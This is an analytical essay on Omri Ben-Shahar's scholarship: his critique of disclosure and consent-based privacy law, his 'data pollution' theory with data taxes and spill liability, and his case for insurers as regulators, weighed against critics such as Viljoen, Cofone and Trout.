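# Omri Ben-Shahar on liability, insurance and the regulation of harms from data and AI

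## His case against disclosure rules and privacy rights

Omri Ben-Shahar is a law professor at the University of Chicago who works in law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect the incentives of people and firms. According to the university's profile, *Omri Ben-Shahar*, his field is private law, and his recent work is on consumer contracts and the shortcomings of consumer protection. He trained at the Hebrew University and Harvard, taught at Tel Aviv and Michigan, and moved to Chicago in 2008. His best-known book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), written with Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan, attacks the common legal practice of protecting people by giving them information. He has also written on insurance as a substitute for regulation, with Kyle Logue, and on "data pollution", his name for the harm that collecting and using personal data does to other people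 and to public institutions.

### The economics he starts from

Suppose a bakery delivers bread by van. The bakery and its customers gain from the deliveries, but the van may hit a cyclist who has no part in the transaction. The cyclist's risk is an external harm, or externality, because it falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. The social cost of the deliveries is the bakery's own costs plus the cyclist's risk. Say the van has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100,000 injury, which is an expected harm of $2,000. A speed limiter that costs $400 a year would halve that chance, preventing $1,000 of expected harm a year, but a bakery that never pays for injuries has no reason to buy one.

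Liability gives the bakery a reason to take precautions, an effect economists call deterrence. Under negligence, the bakery pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If a court would consider it careless to drive without a $400 limiter, the bakery fits one, and cyclists bear the remaining $1,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the bakery pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. It still fits the limiter, but the price of bread now includes the other $1,000, and the bakery may switch some deliveries to a cargo bike.

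Insurance complicates both rules. If an insurer pays every claim and charges all bakeries the same premium, a bakery that spends $400 on a limiter once again gains nothing financially. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people or firms to take less care because someone else pays for the loss. An insurer can undo it by giving a discount to bakeries that install limiters.

Disclosure rules and privacy rights do not change these prices. They require a firm to inform people or ask their permission, and they rely on people's decisions to keep the firm in check. Ben-Shahar has spent much of his career arguing that people's decisions cannot do this.

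### Why he thinks disclosure fails

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires firms to give people information and leaves the choice to them. Examples include mortgage papers, surgical consent forms and website privacy policies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) criticized mandated disclosure itself, whereas most critics had blamed bad drafting. Their working paper, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, appeared in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* the following year.

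The first premise is that people do not read disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen followed the browsing of more than 90,000 American households and found that one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's literature review, *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019). Even among 144 computer security professionals in a survey cited by the same review, fewer than 11% in each region said they always read the privacy policies of the websites they visited.

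Most people could not use a data policy even if they read it. To choose well between two policies, they would have to know what the clauses mean in practice, how likely each harm is and what a rival service would do, and a form cannot give them that experience. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American users of email and social media excerpts from Google's and Facebook's policies. Some saw older, vague wording and others saw newer, explicit wording. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that the wording made no measurable difference, although there was evidence that participants had read closely. Many thought they had agreed to practices they found "highly intrusive", even when they had seen only the vague version.

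Ben-Shahar concludes from these two premises that consent gives people little protection. A click on "I agree" records that a firm followed a procedure, whether or not anyone weighed a risk.

Reformers usually answer that notices should be shorter and clearer. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested this in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*. They hired a market research firm to run a survey about risky sexual behaviour, which they presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six privacy notices. All six described the same terrible policy, under which the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurers and take no great care to secure it. Only the presentation varied, from a notice that followed every recommended practice (clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organisation, readable type) to one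 that followed none. A control group saw a blank screen.

The recommended practices had little or no effect on how well respondents understood the notice, how willing they were to share intimate information, or what rights they expected to have. "People were very pleased with our policy," Adam Chilton told a conference, and the people who had seen the blank screen were satisfied too. The two researchers expected suspicion because Ben-Shahar had already published the view that the data later supported, so they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data and told colleagues why.

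The experiment is strong evidence against tidier privacy notices but weaker evidence against disclosure in general, because people who have already agreed to fill in a survey have little to decide, unlike a borrower comparing two loans. Other research has found that presentation can help people understand terms. The Behavioural Insights Team started from those findings when it ran six online experiments for the British government in 2018, and its guide for businesses lists techniques that may improve comprehension. Better comprehension among people shown a notice in an experiment is of limited use, though, if only one or two shoppers in a thousand ever open it.

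Susser, in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, accepts much of the criticism of consent but still thinks privacy disclosures are valuable. A published policy is a commitment that journalists can examine and a regulator can enforce, even if no customer has read it. Ben-Shahar's evidence concerns customers, so it does not address this use of notices.

In written testimony to a House committee, Ben-Shahar (2017) advised Congress to look for remedies other than "disclosure and transparency" if it thought data collection posed risks that the law should address.

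### Privacy as a means, with a price

Ben-Shahar also opposes laws that would protect privacy without relying on consent, by banning some kinds of data collection even when people agree to them. He makes this argument in two draft chapters that he circulated to a colloquium at New York University. They are from a book that is under contract with Harvard University Press and not yet published. The Social Science Research Council announces it on its website as *Fear of Data*, while a bookseller lists it under the earlier title, *Why Fear Data*, at 224 pages and due about 5 January 2027. The published text may differ from the drafts.

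In *Why Fear Data*, Ben-Shahar writes that privacy began as a means to other ends. People need some privacy to form friendships, see a doctor without shame or try out an opinion, and a law that protects it is worth having to the extent that it serves such ends without burdening everyone else too much. He argues that once lawmakers treat data privacy as a fundamental right, they stop asking whether a restriction serves any of those ends or whom it burdens.

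Ben-Shahar uses the term "data precautionism" for restricting data technologies to prevent feared harms without weighing their benefits. Caution makes sense while nobody can estimate a new technology's dangers, but he objects that privacy law stays just as strict, or grows stricter, after years of use have made it possible to estimate them. His main example is California's refusal to let insurers base prices on tracked driving.

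This overstates the law, at least in Europe. Under the fourth recital of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to data protection is not absolute, and other fundamental rights limit it. His complaint is stronger as a claim about practice, because officials who must weigh privacy against other rights may still examine the intrusion closely and barely consider the benefit lost by restricting the use of data. How far this is true depends on the cases.

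### Finding trafficking victims by their faces

Face-matching software can verify that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks, or search a database for an unknown face. Police use the search function to generate leads. In a trafficking case, they may take a picture from an escort advertisement and look for the same face among missing persons. Victims rarely appear in public, and over 150,000 escort advertisements are posted in the United States each day, too many for officers to look through by hand.

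Ben-Shahar concedes that he has no precise estimate of the benefit, only "a collage of reports". The largest numbers in it all describe the work of one nonprofit, Thorn, so they are not independent evidence. One set comes from a 2018 letter to Congress, in which twenty-one state attorneys general wrote that police had reported using a tool in more than 21,000 investigations over three years and identifying more than 18,000 victims and 6,000 traffickers. The tool is Thorn's Spotlight, but Ben-Shahar quotes the letter with "facial recognition" in square brackets in place of the name. A victim found in an investigation that used Spotlight was not necessarily found by face matching. The other set is Thorn's own (almost 40,000 cases, more than 9,000 children, over 10,000 traffickers). He says nobody has audited Thorn's figures, but the attorneys general were also relying on what police had reported.

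Smaller reports are easier to interpret. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security used a private face-matching tool to identify 311 children in sexually explicit material, and rescued some of them from continuing abuse. In India, a month-long operation in 2020 that relied on a face-matching app recovered more than 3,000 missing children. No one knows how many of these children police would have found anyway. Even if the number is large, leaving these cases out of the policy debate is hard to defend.

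Facial recognition software also harms people when it misidentifies them. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after a false match, and he spent ten days in jail. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after another false match and held him overnight. Both men are Black, as were all the wrongly arrested men whose cases the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill recounts in her book on the technology.

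Ben-Shahar has two answers, the first of them technical. Software makes more errors on kinds of faces that were rare in its training data, which is why algorithms developed in China do comparatively well on East Asian faces. He argues that privacy law made the shortage of such images worse. When IBM, Microsoft and Google trained their systems on photographs from the website Flickr, plaintiffs sued them under an Illinois statute, seeking $5,000 per image. More training images and better models have narrowed the racial gap, as critics of the technology now admit.

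His second answer is that a match is a lead and never proof, and that Parks and Williams went to jail because police skipped the ordinary steps of an investigation. That is right as advice to police, but he credits the technology when officers use a match to rescue a child and blames the officers when they use one to jail the wrong man. A fair count has to include both the benefits and the harms of the software as police actually use it.

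His final position is moderate. He wants freer use for grave crimes, less for petty ones, and safeguards at the point of arrest. Much of that is compatible with a ban that has exceptions, and the EU's AI Act exempts searches for trafficking victims. He replies that such exceptions seldom work in practice, but his evidence is thin. He cites an opinion by the EU's data protection supervisor on a plan to strengthen police work against smuggling and trafficking. The supervisor acknowledged the plan's importance and asked whether its effect on migrants' privacy was "actually justified". Ben-Shahar takes this as proof that rescue ranks below privacy, but the supervisor could as easily have been weighing the two, which is what Ben-Shahar asks for.

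### The delayed heart-attack trial

In medicine he objects to the consent form. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule limits what clinics may release from a patient's record, and the Common Rule makes researchers seek approval from an ethics board, which normally insists on informed consent. The burden is heaviest for studies that only analyse old records, because researchers must trace former patients and ask them again. In one registry of heart patients, 96% agreed to follow-up when they could consent orally, but 34% agreed after HIPAA required a more formal procedure. Those who agreed under the new procedure were older and had lower mortality, so the rule distorted the sample as well as shrinking it.

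Nobody can count the discoveries that such rules prevented, so Ben-Shahar uses the example of a trial that they slowed. In the 1980s, the ISIS-2 trial tested clot-dissolving treatment on heart-attack patients in sixteen countries. American subjects had to sign a 1,750-word form, while British doctors could obtain consent with a brief mention of research. Enrolment in the United States lagged far behind Britain, which delayed the result by an estimated eight months. About 20,000 American patients a month were eligible for the treatment, or 160,000 over the delay. Ben-Shahar multiplies this by a 5.6% gain in survival to estimate that the delay caused close to 9,000 deaths.

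He writes that the treatment reduced vascular mortality "by 5.6%", which suggests a relative reduction. The 5.6% is an absolute reduction, about 5.6 fewer deaths per hundred patients, and the relative reduction was 42%. The multiplication needs the absolute figure, so that step is correct. If 5.6% were the relative reduction, the same calculation would have given only about 1,200 deaths.

Ben-Shahar's calculation leaves out uptake, the share of eligible patients who receive a new treatment once it becomes standard. Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, his co-author on disclosure, devised the method he relies on and included uptake in it. With uptake at 75%, their total is 6,538 deaths, according to Hunter (2015), *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* gives a range of 3,600 to 10,000 for this one trial. The length of the delay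 is the least certain input, because it assumes that American doctors would have enrolled patients as fast as British ones did if they had used a lighter consent form.

Hunter objects to the method as well as the number. He argues that researchers have an ethical duty to obtain some form of informed consent with or without a regulator, so the time it takes should not be blamed on regulation. He also argues that most trials do not find a treatment that saves lives, so delaying them causes no deaths, and that researchers work on something else while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research barely falls. The last point is weak here, because the researchers' other work did nothing for heart-attack patients in the months before the ISIS-2 result came out. The point about duty is stronger, because ISIS-2 gave drugs to seriously ill people, and Ben-Shahar accepts that in invasive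 research a consent form may alert subjects to real risks. His case against consent is strongest for studies of old records, where the risk is small and the signature protects almost nobody, but his most striking death toll comes from invasive research.

### Dignity, domination and the limits of rights

Some defenders of privacy would reject lives saved as the measure. The philosopher Anita Allen, in *Unpopular Privacy* (2011), calls privacy a "foundational good" and holds that people should not be free to sign all of it away, just as they may not sign away their basic liberties. Ben-Shahar admires the book and does not dispute her account of what privacy is worth, but objects that it lacks a test for when another interest should outweigh privacy.

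He presses the objection with a case involving a very strong privacy interest. Clinics in Malawi moved HIV patients from paper to electronic records, which let staff notice who had dropped out of treatment. Researchers estimated that deaths fell by 28% within five years, and by 44% among children under ten. Many patients refused an electronic record for fear of stigma, and parents could refuse on behalf of their children. If dignity is decisive, clinics must honor those refusals regardless of the consequences. Ben-Shahar would let the clinic keep the record but would strictly limit who else could see it, which would protect much of what Allen cares about.

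The argument from domination is harder for him to answer. It holds that a person whom a firm or government can watch and penalise at will is less free even if the power goes unused, so counting bad outcomes misses the injury. Karen Levy, in *Data Driven* (2022), describes long-haul truckers whose employers must by law track them, and who feel that they have lost command of their own cabs. Ben-Shahar grants that the truckers' trade-off is "real and difficult". For consumers, he answers that the imbalance of power has other causes, such as the difficulty of taking their data to a competitor, and that a central data bank open to any insurer the customer authorises would help them more than privacy rules would. Such a bank might well lower prices, but it would also enlarge the store of information that somebody could misuse.

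Ben-Shahar also defends tracking by pointing out that drivers choose to enrol and can leave when they like. His own work on disclosure weakens this argument, because if people who click "I agree" have not understood the terms, their agreement is poor evidence that tracking respects their autonomy. He partly concedes this when he writes of his "great sympathy" for the view that consent does not make every data transaction legitimate.

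Several privacy scholars now share his doubts about leaving protection to the individual. Daniel Solove of George Washington University, whose article *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) Ben-Shahar cites, argues that rights to consent, access or deletion ask too much of people who face hundreds of firms, and that they can play only a supporting role. A later article by Solove says the law should regulate data uses according to their harm and risk, which is close to Ben-Shahar's own test. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Ignacio Cofone agrees that users cannot police firms through notices, but concludes that government must therefore dictate the substance of privacy protection for them.

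So the failure of consent by itself counts only against one way of enforcing privacy law. Ben-Shahar's position also depends on the claim that the gravest harms of data are not privacy harms to the individual. In *The Privacy Fallacy*, Cofone disputes that claim with the case of Clara Sorrenti, whose harassers found and shared her home address, exposed intimate family documents and sent armed police to her door with a false report. Cofone also compares the data industry to polluters, but the victims he has in mind are people like Sorrenti, who are harmed through their own information.

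## Data pollution and the remedies he proposes

Ben-Shahar also compares the data industry to polluters. He argues that a database can harm people who never gave it any information, just as factory smoke harms people who never bought anything from the factory. *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar 2018), a draft he presented at Stanford, extends the point to public institutions such as elections. The final article came out in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2019, and a Russian journal published a translation (Ben-Shahar 2022). In the translation's English abstract, he complains that lawmakers focus "solely on privacy protection" and have largely ignored "how the information given by people affects others".

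### Facebook and Equifax

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested data from at least 87 million Facebook users to target political advertising, according to Harvard Law School's *Why your online data isn't safe*. If false advertising aimed with their data distorted the 2016 presidential election, it harmed the whole electorate, including people who had never opened a Facebook account. A privacy lawyer would treat the 87 million users as the victims, but Ben-Shahar points out that many of them may have been content with how they voted. He says only that the advertising may have changed the result, and nobody has shown that it did, so the case illustrates a type of harm without establishing its size.

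Ben-Shahar's clearest example of data pollution is the fitness app Strava. Its users shared maps of their runs, and the combined map revealed secret American military sites, because hardly anyone except the people stationed there was exercising in the middle of the Sahara. The runners had shared their routes willingly, but the map harmed national security.

The Equifax breach fits the definition less neatly. In 2017 thieves stole the credit bureau's files on 143 million people, and the obvious victims of the resulting fraud are those people. Ben-Shahar finds the external harm in who pays for the fraud. American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised charges to $50, so banks bear most of the cost of card fraud and recover it through higher fees and prices for everyone. Careful customers pay as much as careless ones, so customers have little reason to look for a company with better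 security. Semuels (2025), in *Why aren't companies held accountable for data breaches*, describes a further spillover in which hackers use information from one breach to get into other companies' systems. The hours that victims spend clearing up identity theft (about seven on average) remain a private harm, which a privacy lawyer would also count.

Ben-Shahar also includes harm to identifiable outsiders. When Google scanned the messages of Gmail users, it also scanned what their correspondents wrote, and some of those people may have avoided Gmail for that reason. A customer of a DNA-testing service reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to a test. Ben-Shahar added further examples to the 2019 version. These were political polarisation and online echo chambers, whose extent communication researchers dispute, and the ransoms that firms pay to hackers, which encourage attacks on other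 firms.

### An answer to the privacy paradox

People say in surveys that they value their data highly, yet they give it away for very little. Scholars call this the privacy paradox. Ben-Shahar resolves it by arguing that people worry about what databases do to society but are fairly relaxed about what happens to their own information. They keep sharing because the service is useful to them and because one person's restraint would not protect an election.

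Ben-Shahar does not test this explanation, and some of his evidence counts against it. One survey he cites found that 85% of consumers wanted businesses to do more to protect "their data", which sounds like concern for themselves. Later in the draft, when he explains why markets fail, he writes that people "remain largely unaware of any public harmful effect". If so, they can hardly be anxious about it. Simple misunderstanding, which he documents in his work on disclosure, would explain the paradox at least as well.

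His case for regulation does not depend on solving the paradox, because any harm a data transaction does to outsiders is real regardless of how the two parties feel about it.

### Why contracts and tort suits fail

Contracts don't limit data pollution because the harm falls on neither party. Ben-Shahar's best evidence is that terms are stricter where the harm falls on the customer. Adult websites and cloud storage services promise stronger data protection than most, just as people refuse to buy heaters that would fill their own homes with fumes.

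Even for private harms the market works badly, because customers cannot judge a firm's security before a breach and often cannot afterwards. Ratings do not solve this. PrivacyGrade, a Carnegie Mellon service that scored apps on the gap between what users expected and what the app did, gave Facebook and Strava an A. Ben-Shahar wonders whether they did so well because users expected so little. A firm with excellent security may also prefer not to advertise it, because doing so would remind customers that the whole class of product is risky.

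Tort law is supposed to deal with harm that contracts ignore, but a claimant has to prove causation. Suppose thieves take the same Social Security number from five careless firms and somebody uses it for fraud three years later. The victim cannot show that any one of the five breaches was more likely than not the source, so all five firms escape liability. The difficulty has grown since Ben-Shahar wrote. Semuels reports that firms sent nearly 1.7 billion breach notices in 2024, roughly five for every American. Strict liability would not help, because it removes the need to prove carelessness but not the need to prove causation.

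The size of the loss is another obstacle. Most courts have treated anxiety and the risk of future fraud as too speculative to compensate, and in *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011) a federal appeals court refused to count even the money people had spent monitoring their accounts. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a risk of future harm cannot by itself support a federal suit for damages. Nobody can bring a claim for public harms, such as damage to the integrity of an election, because private claimants can sue only for their own losses.

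A claimant who overcomes all this still recovers too little to deter the firm properly. Ronen Avraham makes this point in a review of the draft for Jotwell: compensation covers the victim's loss and leaves out everyone else's. (Avraham is a sympathetic reader, and Ben-Shahar thanks him in the paper.)

Ben-Shahar criticizes ordinary tort suits but supports a redesigned form of liability that a public authority can enforce without any victim proving a loss. He takes this form of liability, along with his two other instruments, from environmental law, which developed because private suits had failed to control industrial pollution.

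### Limits on collection and use

The most direct instrument is a rule about what data firms may collect, how long they may keep it and whom they may give it to. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, firms may collect only what they need for a stated purpose. A shop may record purchases to tailor its offers, but it may not gather data on its customers' social contacts, and it must delete the files of people who close their accounts. A rule against passing user data to outsiders could have stopped the transfer to Cambridge Analytica.

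Ben-Shahar accepts that such limits reduce pollution but objects that they also reduce the benefits of data and discourage innovation. A regulator has to decide in advance which uses are harmful, he argues, but nobody knows what a dataset will reveal until someone studies it. His main example is the use of internet searches to detect epidemics, though Google's flu tracker overestimated the 2012–13 season by a factor of about two, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. A better example of his is work by two Chicago colleagues, who used search data to estimate hate crimes that victims had not reported. A strict limit on data about race or religion, meant to protect minorities, could prevent such research.

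He considers softer versions and finds fault with most of them. Under a permit system, officials would refuse too many uses of data, because the public notices harm from a use they allowed but never hears of a benefit they blocked. Or they would settle for checking consent forms, as he complains research ethics boards do. Tradable permits helped cut sulphur dioxide from American power stations, but trade in data permits would let one firm buy all the pieces of data and combine them, and much of the danger lies in that combination. He is more hopeful about requiring up-to-date security technology.

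Ben-Shahar writes that if large databases do disproportionate harm to outsiders, the law could limit the size of Amazon, Facebook and Google without proof that they harm competition. This is an unexpected conclusion for a Chicago law-and-economics scholar.

### A data tax

In the Stanford draft, Ben-Shahar concludes that a data tax is "perhaps the most promising technique", although Avraham remarks that readers have to work out for themselves which instrument Ben-Shahar prefers.

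Someone who buys a product on Walmart.com leaves a record of location, device and browsing history, while someone who pays the same price in cash at a Walmart store leaves no personal data. A data tax would make the online purchase slightly more expensive. In *Beyond Disclosure*, a later set of lecture slides, Ben-Shahar sets out three steps. The government would begin with a nominal charge, then make the rate rise with the amount of data, and finally adjust it for how sensitive the data is and how much the collector needs it. A hospital would pay less than a gym for the same health record, and a gym less than a social network. He thinks even the nominal charge would be useful, because firms that collect data for free have no reason to ask whether they need it.

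Whether firms or users pay the tax makes little economic difference, since firms would pass at least part of it on in their prices. Ben-Shahar still prefers to charge users, because a person with 1,000 Facebook friends exposes more people than a person with 100, and because he wants users to see themselves as polluters. He does not consider that the tax would fall hardest on people who accept tracking because they need the discount. AT&T once charged extra for broadband without tracking, and most customers took the cheaper plan.

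Avraham goes further and suggests making users legally liable, for instance when someone clicks a malicious link and infects a friend's computer, and requiring everyone online to carry insurance.

In *Radical Markets* (2018), the economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner instead propose making firms pay people for their data. Ben-Shahar answers that this only moves money between firms and users, who cause the pollution together. It leaves outsiders no better off and gives users a new reason to share their data, so he compares it to "paying people to pollute". Cofone objects to data ownership on similar grounds in *Beyond Data Ownership*, arguing that a firm has no incentive to reduce the harm it does with data it has bought.

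A more basic problem with the data tax is that nobody knows the right rate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the harm from a record depends on what a firm combines it with and how well the firm protects it. Two firms with identical databases would pay the same tax even if one left its servers open. It is also unclear whether data should be taxed or subsidised, because it can benefit outsiders too. Ben-Shahar argues that firms can capture most of these benefits by selling them, but he concedes that some are too diffuse to sell. He concludes that "some form of data tax or subsidy" is justified, which does not by itself support choosing a tax.

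### Liability for spills, with compulsory insurance

Under spill liability, whoever releases data pays an amount that the state sets according to the expected social harm. Oil companies already face something similar. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP well over $40 billion. Nobody can clean up spilled data the way they can oil, so the law has to rely on deterrence.

In a hypothetical example, a data breach at a firm would do $50 million of harm. The firm could spend $300,000 a year on security that cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1%, which would prevent $500,000 in expected harm a year. If lawsuits recover only a tenth of the harm, a breach costs the firm $5 million, so the security saves it only $50,000 a year and it does not invest. Under full spill liability, the security saves the firm all $500,000, so it invests.

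Full liability fails, however, if the firm cannot pay. If it has only $10 million, it goes bankrupt before covering the harm, and the security saves it just $100,000. Ben-Shahar therefore adds compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that covered the entire $50 million would need to charge at least $1 million a year without the security and $500,000 with it. The firm would then invest in security to lower its premium, provided the insurer checks what the firm has installed.

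To set the payment, he multiplies the average loss from identity theft, $1,500, by the chance that an exposed person suffers it, which he puts between 14% and 30%. The result is $210 to $450 for each leaked Social Security number. He does not apply this to Equifax, but at those rates a breach exposing 143 million people would mean a fine of $30 billion to $64 billion. In 2019 Equifax settled with federal agencies and the states for at least $575 million, or about $4 a person. After the breach, Danielle D'Onfro had complained in *The best way to hold Equifax accountable* that American law did not require the company to pay the actual cost of such harm. On Ben-Shahar's figures, the settlement was far below that cost.

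But his figures are too high for this purpose. He also cites an estimate that 15% of people suffer identity theft during their lives, so many people in a breached database would have become victims anyway. The fine should reflect only the increase in risk that the breach caused, as he recognises when he discusses tort damages. He cites a survey that put the cost of all identity fraud in the United States at $16.8 billion in one year, and the lower Equifax fine would be about twice that. Some of the harm from a breach comes in later years, but a single breach is unlikely to cause that much harm.

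Ben-Shahar's other method avoids this error by starting from the total. The authorities would estimate the harm from all breaches and divide it among the firms responsible, according to how much data each one spilled, how sensitive it was and how poor their security had been. A firm with a tenth of the responsibility would pay for a tenth of the harm, even though nobody could say which victims it had harmed. Ben-Shahar calls this a move to proportionate liability in the introduction to the 2019 article, and "market share solutions" in the slides. American courts had used the idea for women harmed by the drug DES, who could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The total still has to be right, and $16.8 billion would be too much, since some thieves get their information from a stolen wallet or a dishonest relative rather than from a breach.

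Ben-Shahar would also reduce the payment, perhaps to nothing, for a firm that was not at fault. As under negligence, a careful firm would then have no reason to consider whether it holds too much data. He partly addresses this problem with higher fines for spilling data that a firm did not need to collect, but a regulator would then have to judge what data each business needs. He thought regulators would do this badly when he discussed limits on collection.

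### Harms without a price

For stolen financial data, these are estimation problems that better surveys would reduce. In the Facebook case, by contrast, Ben-Shahar asks what cost figure anyone could attach to a distorted presidential election, and he offers none. He designed spill liability mainly for accidental releases, whereas Facebook knowingly let outside developers take data about its users and their friends.

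A data tax could reach political uses of data, but only crudely. If the rate ignored the content of a message, a campaign that used data to find unregistered voters would pay the same as one that used it to lie to them. If the rate depended on content, the government in power would be setting the tax on its opponents' speech. American courts would almost certainly strike down such a tax, and they might object to milder rules too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy records for marketing as protected speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted it. A general limit on transferring user data, for every buyer and purpose, looks safer in court and would have done more in the Cambridge Analytica case. It is therefore the best of the three instruments for the harm that gave the theory most of its urgency, although Ben-Shahar is least enthusiastic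 about it.

### Who saw the social harm first

Others had made the comparison with pollution before Ben-Shahar. In 2006 Dennis Hirsch proposed that privacy regulators learn from environmental law, and discussed an emissions fee for spam. In 2015 Michael Froomkin proposed that organisations planning mass surveillance publish something like an environmental impact statement. Ben-Shahar credits both in a long footnote, and correctly distinguishes his work from theirs because the external cost they had in mind was the loss of privacy to the people under surveillance.

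Ben-Shahar's claim that scholars neglected the externality problem is less convincing against James Nehf, who wrote in 2003 of "external costs beyond the direct injury to the individuals involved", such as the costs of a breach that firms pass on to the public. Ben-Shahar says nearly the same about Equifax. In the draft he claims that scholars had "entirely neglected" the problem, but in the translated text of the 2019 article he says only that they often ignore it, which is fairer. His own contribution is to separate public harm from privacy altogether, so that Strava's map counts as pollution even if every runner was happy to share, and to work through what each environmental instrument would do about such harm.

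### Viljoen's alternative

Several scholars have since made similar arguments. In *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms of Platform Personalization*, Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett criticise existing proposals for taking an individualistic view of data. In *The Public Trust in Data*, Huq (2022) also argues that the losses fall on society at large, and draws on the public trust doctrine, under which governments hold resources such as shorelines for everyone's benefit.

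Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at Michigan, offers the sharpest contrast. She agrees with Ben-Shahar that individual consent is the wrong test, because data is about relations between people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarizes her argument that a person who discloses information contributes to a dataset that predicts and influences everyone who shares some trait with that person. Viljoen concludes that the public should decide democratically what data to collect and for what purposes. The public could then permit collection from people who object, if the purpose justified it, and could forbid a profitable use that treated some group unjustly, however much the firm was willing to pay.

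Ben-Shahar and Viljoen would disagree about a shop that charges one customer more than another. Zweifel-Keegan reports that at a Federal Trade Commission workshop in 2026, Ben-Shahar defined externalities narrowly, so that people who face a higher price, or who feel watched, have merely made a bad deal. But suppose the shop used the purchases of a customer's neighbours to estimate what she would pay. She took no part in the transactions that produced the data, so she is an outsider to them, like the person who writes to a Gmail user. Her loss looks external by the reasoning of *Data Pollution*, and Viljoen's account explains why better than Ben-Shahar's narrow definition does.

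Ben-Shahar's approach is stronger where officials can measure the loss, as they roughly can for identity theft, because expected harm gives them a figure that critics can check. Viljoen's is stronger for elections and discrimination, where somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can price it. Under her approach, though, a majority may well vote for a use of data that harms a minority.

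## Insurance as a regulator, from tracked drivers to driverless cars

Ben-Shahar's plan for data spills relies on insurers to inspect a firm's security and set its premium accordingly. He and Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan had already made the general case for giving insurers this kind of work in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers have good reasons to make their customers careful, and often know how to do it better than a government agency does. This is their answer to economists' usual worry that insurance makes people careless.

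### How an insurer can make people safer

The reasons are commercial. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer makes more money if it pays fewer claims, so it gains by preventing accidents. An insurer that finds a cheap way to do this can also charge less than its rivals. And an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an agency can set a poor standard without any financial loss.

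In a condensed version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe price as insurers' basic tool. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium of an owner who installs Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have one, the device also protects neighbours' cars, so owners buy too few without an incentive.

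Insurers also set conditions. Some property insurers, for example, require stricter building standards than the law does. Insurers coach their customers, as when pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. After an accident they investigate, and they may refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application. Their claims staff turn the law's vague standard of reasonable care into simple rules, such as presuming that a driver who rear-ends another car is at fault.

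Evidence that these tools work is limited. The best evidence in the condensed article comes from workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work regardless of fault. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that linking premiums to a firm's accident record made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

### Safer than what?

In the main sceptical reply, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that most of these tools only limit harm that insurance itself causes. Suppose a firm without insurance would cause $100,000 of harm a year. Once insured, it takes less care, and the harm rises to $130,000. The insurer's inspections and discounts then reduce the harm to $110,000. The insurer has undone most of the moral hazard, but the public would still be safer if the firm had no insurance.

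Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this as the right comparison. (Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.) He looks for situations in which people take too little care even without insurance, because insurers can then improve on that level of care. One example is when a firm would go bankrupt before paying for the harm it caused. Ben-Shahar's compulsory insurance for data spills targets such firms, so the objection is weaker against it than against most insurance.

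Trout also collects cases in which insurers failed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought car insurance. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them to avoid lawsuits, and do much less to improve the workplace. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach.

Trout explains that a liability insurer can cut its costs by preventing harm or by defeating claims, and it will do whichever is cheaper. He therefore favours clear and strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. Trout's argument counts against one detail of Ben-Shahar's plan for data spills, the reduced payment for firms that were not at fault. The reduction would give insurers a reason to spend money on collecting evidence of good security instead of on improving security.

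Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), add that insurers as a group depend on risk for their business. Each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents this year, but the industry would shrink if accidents became rare. According to Trout, other scholars dispute that insurers act on this shared interest.

### Storms at a discount

In *The Perverse Effects of Subsidized Weather Insurance* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Logue give a counterexample of their own. Governments sell much of America's insurance against floods and coastal wind, and they charge too little to cover the risk. The two argue that this has encouraged people to build, and rebuild, in the path of storms. A family that pays a low premium on a beach house has little reason to live further inland.

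Politicians defend the subsidies as help for working families. In *Under the Weather*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2015) tested that defence with data from Citizens, a state-owned insurer that covers most of the Florida coast against wind. By law, the data include an estimate of how much more Citizens would have to charge for each policy to cover the risk. In some of the paper's results, a 1% increase in household wealth was associated with an increase of more than 1% in the subsidy.

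Insurance can regulate behaviour only if premiums reflect risk and the insurer loses money when they do not. Citizens meets neither condition, because state rules hold its premiums down and Florida's taxpayers cover any shortfall.

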